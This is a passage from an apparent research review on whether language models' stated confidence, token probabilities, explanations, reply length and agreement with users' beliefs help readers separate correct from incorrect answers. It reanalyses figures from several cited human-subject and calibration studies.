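The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Researchers usually ask for a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase such as "somewhat high". The reply is ordinary generated text, so it may reflect how people usually write about confidence as well as the model's chance of being right. Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities have generally separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence has.

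Some recent models do well on this measure. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for an answer and a confidence score on MMLU, school mathematics problems and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average AUC was 0.88 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 0.84 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 0.79 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.74 for Qwen3-30B, the lowest of the six. But results depend heavily on the test. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, discussed in the previous section, reports only 0.649 for the later GPT-5.4 on MMLU alone.

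The models used very little of the scale. For each model, the three most common numbers made up between 78 and 92 percent of its replies. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68 percent of questions and was right on only 79 percent of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and it was right 85 percent of the time when it did.

Gemini's figures are hard to reconcile with its AUC of 0.79. In a single set of 1,000 answers with Gemini's overall accuracy of 78 percent, they would put about 144 of the 220 wrong answers at a confidence of 100. Even if the lower scores perfectly separated right from wrong among the remaining answers, the AUC couldn't exceed 0.57. The published figures are averages over three sets of questions, and large differences between the sets could explain some of the discrepancy, but the AUC needs an independent check. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 allows an AUC of up to 0.93,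 so its reported 0.88 is plausible.

Dai and Wang found that every model's confidence was slightly more informative, relative to the model's ability at the task, on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. Cutting the scale to 0 to 5 made their confidence less informative. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models still gave numbers near the top.

Models that write out long reasoning before answering aren't necessarily better at judging their answers. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models assess themselves, describes work in which long reasoning improved accuracy but made self-assessment worse. In another study it cites, reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting whether they would succeed at a task. Reasoning can also reinforce a mistake, leaving the model highly confident in a wrong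 answer.

Reasoning also makes token probabilities harder to interpret. Once the model has written an argument for option B, it is likely to give the letter B a probability near 1, even if its earlier reasoning was uncertain. Researchers would have to generate the whole line of reasoning again to find out whether the model might have reached a different answer, so repeated sampling takes a lot of computation.

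### How training on human preferences changes confidence

After a model's first training on text, its probabilities tend to match its accuracy fairly well. Further training on human preferences makes the match worse. Kadavath and colleagues found that models with this further training looked badly overconfident, but that dividing their raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed the problem. On a question with two options, this would lower a confidence of 95 percent to 76 percent and one of 60 percent to 54 percent. The answers would stay in the same order, so the AUC wouldn't change. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that this correction couldn't fix.

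Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in six recent open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On MMLU, training the models to follow instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also ECE by 13.1 points. The chat format, which labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant, raised ECE by another 2.7 points. In Qwen3-4B, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24. This training usually combines example replies with human preferences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preferences. Both studies measured calibration, not how much this training affects a model's ability to separate right from wrong answers.

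### Confidence in answers presented as the model's own

Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a multiple-choice question with one of the four options given as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They repeated this for all four options. In one version the answer was in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, and in the other it was in the user's message.

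Placing the answer in the assistant's message raised confidence by an average of 15.8 percentage points when measured with P(True), 18.1 when models were asked for a percentage and 26.8 when they were asked for a phrase. With GPT-5.2, the increases were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. This is the opposite of what one would expect from sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with their users.

Only one of the four options can be correct, so consistent confidence scores for them should add up to 100 percent. Depending on the method, the average total was between about 198 and 315 percent when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and between 135 and 243 percent when they came from the user. The models were therefore overconfident in both versions.

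The wording may be part of the cause. When asking for a percentage, the researchers wrote "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the 18.1 points measure the combined effect of wording and position. Whatever the cause, the remedy is to present the answer as someone else's before asking for a confidence score, which reduced calibration error in all six models, though by very little in some. This would improve discrimination only if it lowered confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. The study doesn't report AUCs, which would measure discrimination.

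### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also train models to give more informative confidence scores. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the most common one came up. They then found how accurate the model was on questions with that level of agreement, and trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence. After training, the model can give a score in a single reply.

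With GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), from 0.53 to 0.76 on school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.83 on trivia. Accuracy hardly changed, so better answers don't explain the rise in AUC.

The gains were smaller on subjects not covered in training. A model trained on all three sets improved from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions, from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal ones and from 0.67 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA. Its calibration on TruthfulQA worsened, with ECE rising from 0.10 to 0.18.

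Models that had learned to rate their confidence in single answers were no better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and training on that choice didn't improve their ratings. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks together raised its AUC to 0.79 on the medical questions and 0.66 on the legal ones. Llama 3.1 70B also gave better ratings after the joint training, but it was worse at comparing questions than a version trained only to compare.

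This training can't teach a model to recognise its consistent errors. The target depends only on how often the model's answers agree, so a question to which it gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten has the same target as one that it gets right every time.

### Which signals users can obtain

Someone using an ordinary chat service can ask the model for a confidence score, preferably in a new conversation that presents the answer as another person's. They can also ask the question several times, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones, and count how many answers agree. This is a rough version of the sampling method.

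A customer using the model through an API, the interface for other programs, can automate the repeated questions and compute discrete semantic entropy from the text alone. Token probabilities and P(True) are available only if the provider returns probabilities. GPT-4's API didn't return them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments but did by the time they published. Without probabilities, a customer could ask "true or false?" many times and use the share of "true" replies in place of P(True). Customers can train a model to state its confidence if the provider offers fine-tuning. A classifier on activations usually requires a model that people can download and run themselves.

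| Signal | What it requires | AUC | Models and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | Token probabilities | 0.71 and 0.77 | Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, trivia, temperature 1 (Cacioli) |
| P(True) | Token probabilities and a second prompt | 0.70 | 2023 models, five sets of questions (Farquhar and colleagues) |
| Semantic entropy | About ten answers and a way to group them | 0.79 | The same models and questions |
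| Classifier on activations | The model's internals and marked answers | 0.69 | The same models and questions |
| Stated number | One reply | 0.74 to 0.88 | Six recent models, three sets of questions (Dai and Wang) |
| Stated number after training | Fine-tuning, then one reply | 0.68 to 0.83 | GPT-4.1-mini, subjects in its training (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth) |

Only the three results from Farquhar and colleagues come from the same models and questions, so the table can't show whether asking a current model to state its confidence as a number works better than sampling ten answers from it.

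## What readers infer from wording, length and explanations

Without these confidence signals, users judge a reply partly by things like its length, whether it gives reasons and how sure it sounds. Any of these can change how readily they accept an answer, correct or incorrect.

A feature can improve discrimination only if it is more common in either right or wrong answers and readers treat it accordingly. Suppose a reader accepts every long answer and rejects every short one. If 70 percent of a model's right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones are long, this rule gives a d′ of 0.52, which is higher than the typical participant's in Experiment 1. If 60 percent of both are long, the d′ is 0, even if the long answers seem persuasive.

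### Length

In Experiment 2, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Each question appeared with replies of all three lengths, shown to different participants. Readers therefore couldn't use length alone to judge whether an answer was right, but the content of the extra words might have helped them.

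Readers were more confident in longer replies, but the extra length did not appear to help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are if there is a real difference than if there is none. For confidence, it was 25 for long against short explanations and above 100 for short explanations against none. The average AUC, which measures how well readers' confidence separated correct from incorrect answers (0.5 is chance), was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements of certainty with no explanation. The Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.23, so the results were about four times as probable if the explanations made no difference to how well readers could tell the answers apart.

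This comes close to testing whether lay readers get anything useful from the explanations. People who saw a bare answer had to rely on their own knowledge, and they did at least as well as people who read a hundred words of reasoning. However, every reply also expressed high, medium or low certainty, which the researchers had varied regardless of whether the answer was right, and readers' ratings followed it. That noise probably explains why both AUCs are below the roughly 0.59 in Experiment 1, and it could hide a small benefit from the explanations.

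*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about length. The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 items adapted from the Watson–Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. Each item came with a GPT-5 response that analysed it and ended in a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants said whether the response was correct. Eight responses were correct, and the researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in the other seven. They sorted the responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length.

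They report how often participants judged right and wrong responses correctly, from which one can calculate acceptance rates, d′ and c.

| Length of response | Correct acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.72 | 0.76 | −0.12 | −0.63 |
| Medium | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.99 | −0.39 |
| Long | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.32 | −0.66 |

Taken at face value, these results show that length had a large effect on readers' ability to tell right conclusions from wrong ones. Readers did this fairly well with medium-length responses, but with short ones they accepted wrong conclusions slightly more often than right ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot" and that designers should limit response length unless the user asks for more detail.

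Dividing 15 responses by length and correctness leaves only two or three in each group. The study didn't compare versions of the same response at different lengths, so the wrong medium-length responses may just have had the most obvious errors. The statistical model allows for some questions being harder than others, but with so few responses it can hardly separate difficulty from length. The 95 percent intervals for the share of wrong responses that participants rejected are wide, at 36 to 71 percent for medium-length responses and 13 to 42 percent for short ones. Experiment 2 is better evidence because it varied length within the same questions and had 179 participants. But its AUC comparison covers only the longest and shortest responses, so a peak somewhere in between is still possible.

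### Explanations and reasoning traces

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* has a cleaner baseline, a group that saw only the answer. The problems came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each group had 25 participants. All had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would mostly be unable to solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight problems, four that everyone saw and four chosen at random from a larger set.

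DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, produced the answers and the reasoning traces, which are the text it wrote before each answer. GPT-4o-mini summarized the traces, and these summaries resemble what most commercial chatbots now show their users. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided arguments.

The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It reports no d′ values, but its figures are enough to calculate them. Half the answers were wrong, so the false acceptance rate follows from the correct acceptance rate and the share of right verdicts:

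false acceptance rate = 1 + correct acceptance rate − 2 × share of right verdicts

When shown the full reasoning trace, participants accepted 76.0 percent of the correct answers and gave the right verdict 60.4 percent of the time, which implies that they also accepted about 55 percent of the wrong answers (1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552).

| Shown with the answer | Correct acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | d′ | c |
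|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Argument for the answer | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Full reasoning trace | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.58 | −0.42 |

People who read the full trace told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read two-sided arguments. The main difference was that trace readers called answers correct more readily. Out of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, they would accept 38 right ones and 28 wrong ones, while readers of the two-sided arguments would accept 34 and 23. Counting both accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, trace readers would judge 60 of the 100 answers correctly and the other group 61.

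The paper supports its claim by stating that the two-sided arguments were the only format with which people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones than the answer-only group did. Its own list of acceptance rates contradicts this. The answer-only group accepted 60.4 percent of right answers and 54.2 percent of wrong ones. With a summary of the reasoning, the figures were 66.0 and 51.0 percent, which is better on both counts. With the full trace they were 75.0 and 54.0 percent, also better on both, if only just for the wrong answers. (These rates differ slightly from those in the table above because the paper's two sets of figures don't quite agree.)

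The paper's text and figures are also inconsistent on "false trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. According to the text, reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust over the baseline. In the figures, however, the answer-only group has the highest false trust, at 47.3 percent, and the other four groups range from 40.9 to 43.9 percent. One-sided arguments did lead people to accept more wrong answers, 58 percent instead of 54, but they also led people to accept many more right ones.

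None of these differences is statistically reliable. Each d′ would have a standard error of about 0.19 even if all the judgments were independent, and they weren't, because each person made eight and half the problems were the same for everyone. The full trace and the two-sided arguments differ by 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.26, so there is no reason to rank one above the other. The full trace's advantage over the bare answer, 0.38, is only about one and a half standard errors. Even the difference in criterion, 0.23 with a standard error of 0.13, falls a little short of the usual threshold of two standard errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show that two-sided arguments differ from other explanations in their effect, or that explanations of any kind help. All five d′ values are low, and the highest corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66.

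Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes 56.5 percent of the time for R1's actual reasoning and 83 percent of the time for the one-sided arguments, which DeepSeek V3 wrote from the question and answer alone.

The published percentages also allow separate estimates of how well people discriminated when they did and didn't find the text helpful. When people called a reasoning trace helpful, they had accepted 89 percent of the right answers and 84 percent of the wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.2. When they called it unhelpful, they had accepted 53 and 22 percent, a d′ of about 0.8. The pattern is reversed for two-sided arguments, with a d′ of about 0.7 for those that people called helpful and close to 0 for the rest. Participants gave these ratings after their verdicts, and someone who had just rejected an answer would have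 had little reason to call the reasoning behind it helpful, so the low d′ for helpful traces may not mean that a satisfying trace makes readers less critical. The subgroups are also small, and each of the two differences in d′ is only about one and a half standard errors.

An example from the paper suggests how two-sided arguments might make people more cautious. One problem asks for the value of an integral, and R1's answer is correct. The case against it lists possible mistakes, such as treating an even function as odd or forgetting a factor of one half, but R1 made neither of these. DeepSeek V3 could write a similar list about almost any answer, so a reader who can't check the algebra learns only that integrals are easy to get wrong.

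### Explanations that bring in evidence

Explanations can be more useful when they contain facts that the reader lacks. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, 16 in each of five groups, to decide whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. One group saw only the claims. Another also read ten Wikipedia passages per claim, and a third read an explanation, including a verdict, that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages. GPT-3.5 is now old, but few later experiments compare explanations with the evidence behind them.

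People who read GPT-3.5's explanations judged 74 percent of the claims correctly, compared with 73 percent for people who read the passages and 59 percent for people who saw only the claims. They took one minute per claim, while readers of the passages took two and a half. But GPT-3.5's verdict was correct for 78 percent of the claims, and the average doesn't show how well people judged the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong.

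| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 0.87 | 0.35 |

Since each claim is either true or false, an accuracy of 0.35 means that readers agreed with 65 percent of the wrong explanations. They agreed with 87 percent of the right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.74 and a c of −0.76. The judgments of people who saw only the claims matched GPT-3.5's verdict, which they had not seen, on 61 percent of the claims it got right and 51 percent of those it got wrong, giving a d′ of 0.25 and a c of −0.15. The explanations therefore seem to have helped readers somewhat in separating right verdicts from wrong ones, and to have made them much more willing to agree. With 16 people per group and only about 70 judgments of wrong explanations, the gain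 in d′ is about two standard errors.

How useful the explanations are depends on how often the model is wrong. In the experiment, readers of the explanations did as well as readers of the passages because GPT-3.5 was usually right. If half the verdicts had been wrong, and readers' accuracy on correct and incorrect verdicts had stayed the same, readers of the explanations would have been right 61 percent of the time and readers of the passages about 67 percent.

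Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many commented that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was faulty. Others wrote that they knew nothing about the topic and simply trusted ChatGPT.

Si and colleagues also tried showing readers arguments on both sides. These readers accepted GPT-3.5's mistakes less often, but their overall accuracy was no better than that of people who read the passages. Part of the improvement may come from the format, because this group didn't see the model's verdict and so couldn't defer to it. In the exam experiment, the answer stayed on the screen next to the arguments.

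Asking GPT-3.5 to argue both sides also produced some very bad arguments. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. GPT-3.5 argued against it by citing proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had been there, and by presenting Neptune's 14 known moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". An attentive reader would discount that argument, but a subtler one against a true claim could mislead readers.

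### Inconsistencies

A reader who knows no astronomy can still notice that the Neptune argument contradicts itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people use such contradictions. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants took inconsistent statements as a sign that ChatGPT was unreliable, and they also looked for sources.

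In the main experiment, 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of replies from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search service built on language models. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation and with and without clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Participants could open the links, so some of this benefit may come from checking the sources rather than from the look of the reply.

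People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. This is the best evidence that an explanation's content can expose an error to someone who doesn't know the subject, but it comes from very few cases. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that ChatGPT and Perplexity happened to produce, which appeared in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. Those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways that also made people doubtful.

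Contradictions can also help only so much because they are rare. If a quarter of wrong answers came with a contradiction and right answers never did, a reader who spotted every contradiction but had no other clue would have an AUC of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63. That is only slightly above what users in Experiment 1 achieved.

Correct answers sometimes contain contradictions too. In one of its correct answers about the colliding carts in Experiment 2, GPT-3.5 first wrote that the carts might not move in the same direction, but ended by saying they would have the same velocity. This was probably because the model had been prompted to sound unsure.

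Readers also miss contradictions. To plant each error in their experiment, Friedman and colleagues left GPT-5's analysis unchanged and altered only the conclusion, so that it contradicted the analysis. Some participants noticed, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Yet participants accepted about three quarters of the altered conclusions in the short responses and more than two thirds in the long ones. They were paid $70 an hour to judge the reasoning as well as the answer, and many came from jobs that involve analysis, so an ordinary user skimming a reply would probably miss more contradictions.

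### Fluency and tone

Less is known about tone. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Plausibility as Failure* that fluent, well-organised text hides errors from readers. Over three rounds, three academics assessed answers to 23 prompts, ranging from travel plans to passengers' rights. The answers came from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat, and the academics did not know which system had written each one.

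The assessors rewarded long answers and long lists of references, often whether or not the references were relevant. One complained that a clear and complete answer was "too brief". When asked what passengers can claim if a bus is late, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat wrote 386. Oliveira and colleagues judged that the longer answer was not proportionately better, although LeChat made plain mistakes, including giving airline rules for a bus journey.

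In the last round, the prompts were about things that don't exist, such as a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education". LeChat's answer gave May 2025 as the date UNESCO adopted the charter and described its contents. Gemini's answer correctly stated that no such charter existed, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field. No assessor objected to Gemini's list. The researchers count this as a failure to spot speculation, though some readers would call the list a reasonable attempt to help.

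These observations are a reason to test whether fluency makes people worse at detecting errors, but they can't show that it does. The assessors were three members of the research team. The study also doesn't compare how often they accepted right and wrong answers of similar fluency, so they may have been more willing to accept any fluent answer, right or wrong. Oliveira and colleagues list tone with fluency and length as shortcuts that readers use to judge expertise, but they rely on older psychological research for this and did not vary tone themselves.

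To test the effect of formality directly, researchers could rewrite the same right and wrong answers in a formal and a casual style and give every reader a mixture. Style would then be unrelated to correctness, as length was in Experiment 2. Formal wording might make readers accept more answers, but it could help them tell right from wrong answers only by making the content easier to follow. Hedges differ from formality because a developer can tie them to the model's confidence. If training a model to sound warm also makes it less accurate, warmth could help people choose between models, but not between one model's answers.

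### Clarifying questions

Cues can also come from the exchange before the answer. Many assistants now ask a question or two before they make a recommendation. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how these questions affect the way people read the recommendation. Each of the 180 participants worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Each task had three firm requirements, which stayed visible beside the chat. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked about two preferences.

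One of the three recommendations met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive. A user could find the error by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements.

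Participants could use the recommendation unchanged or ask for changes. Without clarifying questions, they accepted 61 percent of the correct recommendations and 39 percent of the faulty ones. After clarifying questions, they accepted 76 and 52 percent. Treating these as correct and false acceptance rates, d′ is 0.56 without the questions and 0.66 with them, while c moves from 0 to −0.38. The questions made people more accepting without clearly changing how well they told correct recommendations from faulty ones, since the difference in d′ is well within the sampling error. These estimates of d′ and c are approximate because some people asked for changes to correct recommendations as a matter of taste.

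The average combines two kinds of errors that participants accepted at different rates. Those who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60 percent of the recommendations with an error in a part of the decision it had asked about, such as the installation of the lock. They accepted 43 percent when the error was elsewhere, close to the 39 percent in the group without questions. In their request for changes, they described the error in 23 percent of cases when it was in a part the assistant had asked about and 37 percent when it was elsewhere, compared with 38 percent in the group without questions. Measured against the same correct recommendations, their d′ was 0.45 for errors in the parts the assistant had asked about and 0.88 for errors elsewhere.

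People who had answered questions may have missed more errors partly because they read less carefully. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they didn't rate the assistant as more trustworthy in general. But shorter reading can't explain why errors near a question were missed more often, since participants spent about the same time on recommendations with either kind of error.

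Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations that their design can't separate. People may feel that the matter of installation is settled because they answered a question about it. Or they may like the paragraph about installation because it follows their choice, whereas the assistant picked at random for the part it hadn't asked about. To test which explanation is right, researchers could have the assistant ask the question and then ignore the reply, or follow a preference the user stated without being asked.

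Participants also accepted some errors they said they had noticed. At the end, the researchers described each error and asked whether the participant had spotted it. Participants said they had in 162 of the 360 faulty recommendations, but in about a quarter of those cases they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged. Some may have decided the requirement didn't matter much to them, and others may have noticed the error only when they read the description.

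The errors in this experiment were also relatively easy to catch. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error, even though participants could have found it by opening the sources. The researchers dropped factual errors from the main experiment because so few people caught them that any effect of the clarifying questions would have been hard to see.

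## Agreement with what the user already believes

Users who learn little from an answer's wording may still be able to compare the answer with what they already believe. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will probably accept "Canberra" and doubt "Sydney", however fluent the reply. The strongest version of this idea is that people judge answers mainly by whether they match prior beliefs, and only secondarily by their wording and reasons.

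Agreement between an answer and the user's existing belief can be strong evidence that the answer is right, or no evidence at all, depending on how often the user is right and whether the user and the model make the same errors.

### When agreement is good evidence

In a hypothetical test of 100 four-option questions, a user gets 60 right and a model gets 70 right. Their errors are independent, so the model is as likely to be wrong when the user is right as when the user is wrong. A wrong answer from either is equally likely to be any of the three wrong options. Both are right on 0.6 × 0.7 × 100 = 42 questions. Both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12, and they choose the same wrong option on a third of those, or 4.

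| | Same answer | Different answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Model wrong | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The model is right in 42 of the 46 agreements, or 91 percent, but in only 28 of the 54 disagreements, or 52 percent.

To get an AUC, suppose the user gives one rating to every answer that matches their own and a lower one to every answer that doesn't. Now pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer gets the higher rating if it matches and the wrong one doesn't, the lower rating in the opposite case, and a tie otherwise. With half a point for ties, this works out as:

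AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers that match − share of wrong answers that match)

The user's answer matches 42 of the 70 right answers (0.60) and 4 of the 30 wrong ones (0.13), so the AUC is about 0.73. That is nearly as high as the AUC for GPT-3.5's own confidence in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

Even so, this user should check answers that differ from their own rather than reject them all. In the 54 disagreements, the model is right 28 times, the user 18 times and neither 8 times. A user who always sticks to their own answer will be right 60 percent of the time, the same as if they had never asked the model.

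For a user who guesses, agreement with the model doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A random choice among four options matches the model's answer a quarter of the time whether the model is right or wrong, which gives an AUC of 0.5. If the user's and the model's errors are independent, the AUC depends on the number of possible answers but not on the model's accuracy. For a user who is right 60 percent of the time, the AUC would be 0.60 with two options and about 0.80 for questions with so many possible wrong answers that the user and the model would rarely give the same one.

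In earlier research, lay people answered about 35 percent of questions like those in Experiment 1 correctly. Their answers would match 35 percent of a model's right answers and about 22 percent of its wrong ones, so judging the model by agreement alone would give them an AUC of 0.57. The users in Experiment 1 had AUCs of 0.59 and 0.60 on the multiple-choice questions. Agreement could therefore account for most of their limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

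Shared errors make agreement a weaker cue, even for a knowledgeable user. Suppose the user still correctly answers 60 percent of the questions the model gets right, but gives the same wrong answer as the model on half of the questions it gets wrong. The AUC is then ½ + ½ × (0.60 − 0.50), or 0.55. The model is right in 74 percent of agreements and 65 percent of disagreements, so agreement is only weak evidence that its answer is correct. This user is right at most 57 percent of the time overall. If they were right 60 percent of the time overall, the AUC would be at least 0.57. People and models may well share errors, because models learn from text that contains people's misconceptions.

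### Trust in advisers who agree

People who ask a chatbot a question often don't find out whether the answer was right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied how people learn whom to trust in that situation. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, judged which contained more and said how sure they were. They then heard a virtual adviser's opinion and gave a final answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answers were right about 71 percent of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers.

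If a participant and an adviser make errors independently, the participant can roughly judge the adviser's accuracy by counting how often they agree. A participant who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time on 62 percent of trials (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and with one who is right 60 percent of the time on 54 percent. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. Even a perfect adviser would agree with this participant only 70 percent of the time, so a participant who treated agreement as accuracy could never conclude that an adviser was better than they were. Users who made the same mistake would underrate any language model that knows much more than they do.

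The second experiment, with 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy by controlling when each adviser agreed. Each of the four advisers was right 80 or 60 percent of the time and agreed with the participant 80 or 60 percent of the time. The adviser who was right 60 percent of the time but agreed 80 percent of the time agreed in about five of every six cases where the participant was wrong. When this adviser agreed, the participant was right 69 percent of the time, no better than without advice.

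Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings. However, accurate advisers changed participants' confidence slightly more than inaccurate ones did, an effect that only just reached statistical significance.

Pescetelli and Yeung think participants did this by giving more weight to agreement when they felt sure of their own answer. People are usually more confident when they are right, so an adviser who contradicts their confident answers is probably wrong. In a third experiment, three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but differed in when they agreed. Participants without feedback gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree with them when they were sure. However, the difference in ratings between that adviser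 and one with the opposite pattern wasn't statistically reliable, so the support for this explanation is modest.

Such weighting could help someone who knows little. A person can score 35 percent on four-option questions by knowing 13 percent of the answers and guessing the rest. If they treat every match with their own answers alike, their AUC is 0.57. If they instead firmly accept or reject only the answers to questions they know, and rate all the others the same, a right answer and a wrong one tie only when they know the correct answer to neither question. This happens in 0.87 × 0.87, or 76 percent, of pairs, so the AUC rises to about 0.62, slightly above what users in Experiment 1 achieved.

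Judging dots is very different from reading a chatbot's explanation, and the trust ratings were about advisers, not single answers. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) studied a situation closer to everyday use of AI. They found that agreement with a machine learning model affected how much people relied on it when they had no information about its performance. The effect changed once people learned how accurate the model was overall. But overall accuracy, like Ruth's 80 percent, is the same for every answer, so people can't use it to tell which answers are wrong.

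### Decision aids that make human mistakes

Agreement with an adviser is poor evidence that the adviser is right if the adviser makes the same mistakes as everyone else. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) first had 305 people judge whether a face belonged to someone over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. They then designed equally accurate decision aids that made errors on the cases most people got wrong, on the cases most people got right, or at random.

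In the main experiment, 596 new participants each made 50 predictions, answering once before they saw the aid's advice and again afterwards. They learned the correct answer after each of the first 25 predictions but not after any of the last 25.

The paper reports how often participants' first answers matched each aid's advice. This is enough to estimate how good a cue agreement was, if the groups were about the same size. On a question with two options:

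share both right = ½ × (agreement rate + person's accuracy + aid's accuracy − 1)

Participants' first answers agreed with those of the aids with human-like errors in 74.4 percent of cases. Participants were right about 63.3 percent of the time, and the aids' average accuracy was 75.3 percent. These rates imply that both were right in 56.5 percent of cases, so participants' first answers matched 75 percent of the aids' right answers (56.5 ÷ 75.3) and 72 percent of the wrong ones.

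| Where the aid's errors fell | Right advice that matched | Wrong advice that matched | AUC from agreement | Opposing advice taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where most people err | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 43% |
| At random | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 31% |
| Where most people are right | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 26% |

Participants were most willing to replace their own answer with one from the aids whose agreement was the weakest evidence that an answer was correct. They also rated these aids as about 6 percentage points more accurate than aids that erred on easy cases, although the two kinds were equally accurate. But they didn't rate them reliably higher than aids with random errors. The difference in ratings may come more from the absurd mistakes participants saw in the first half than from participants favoring aids that agreed with them.

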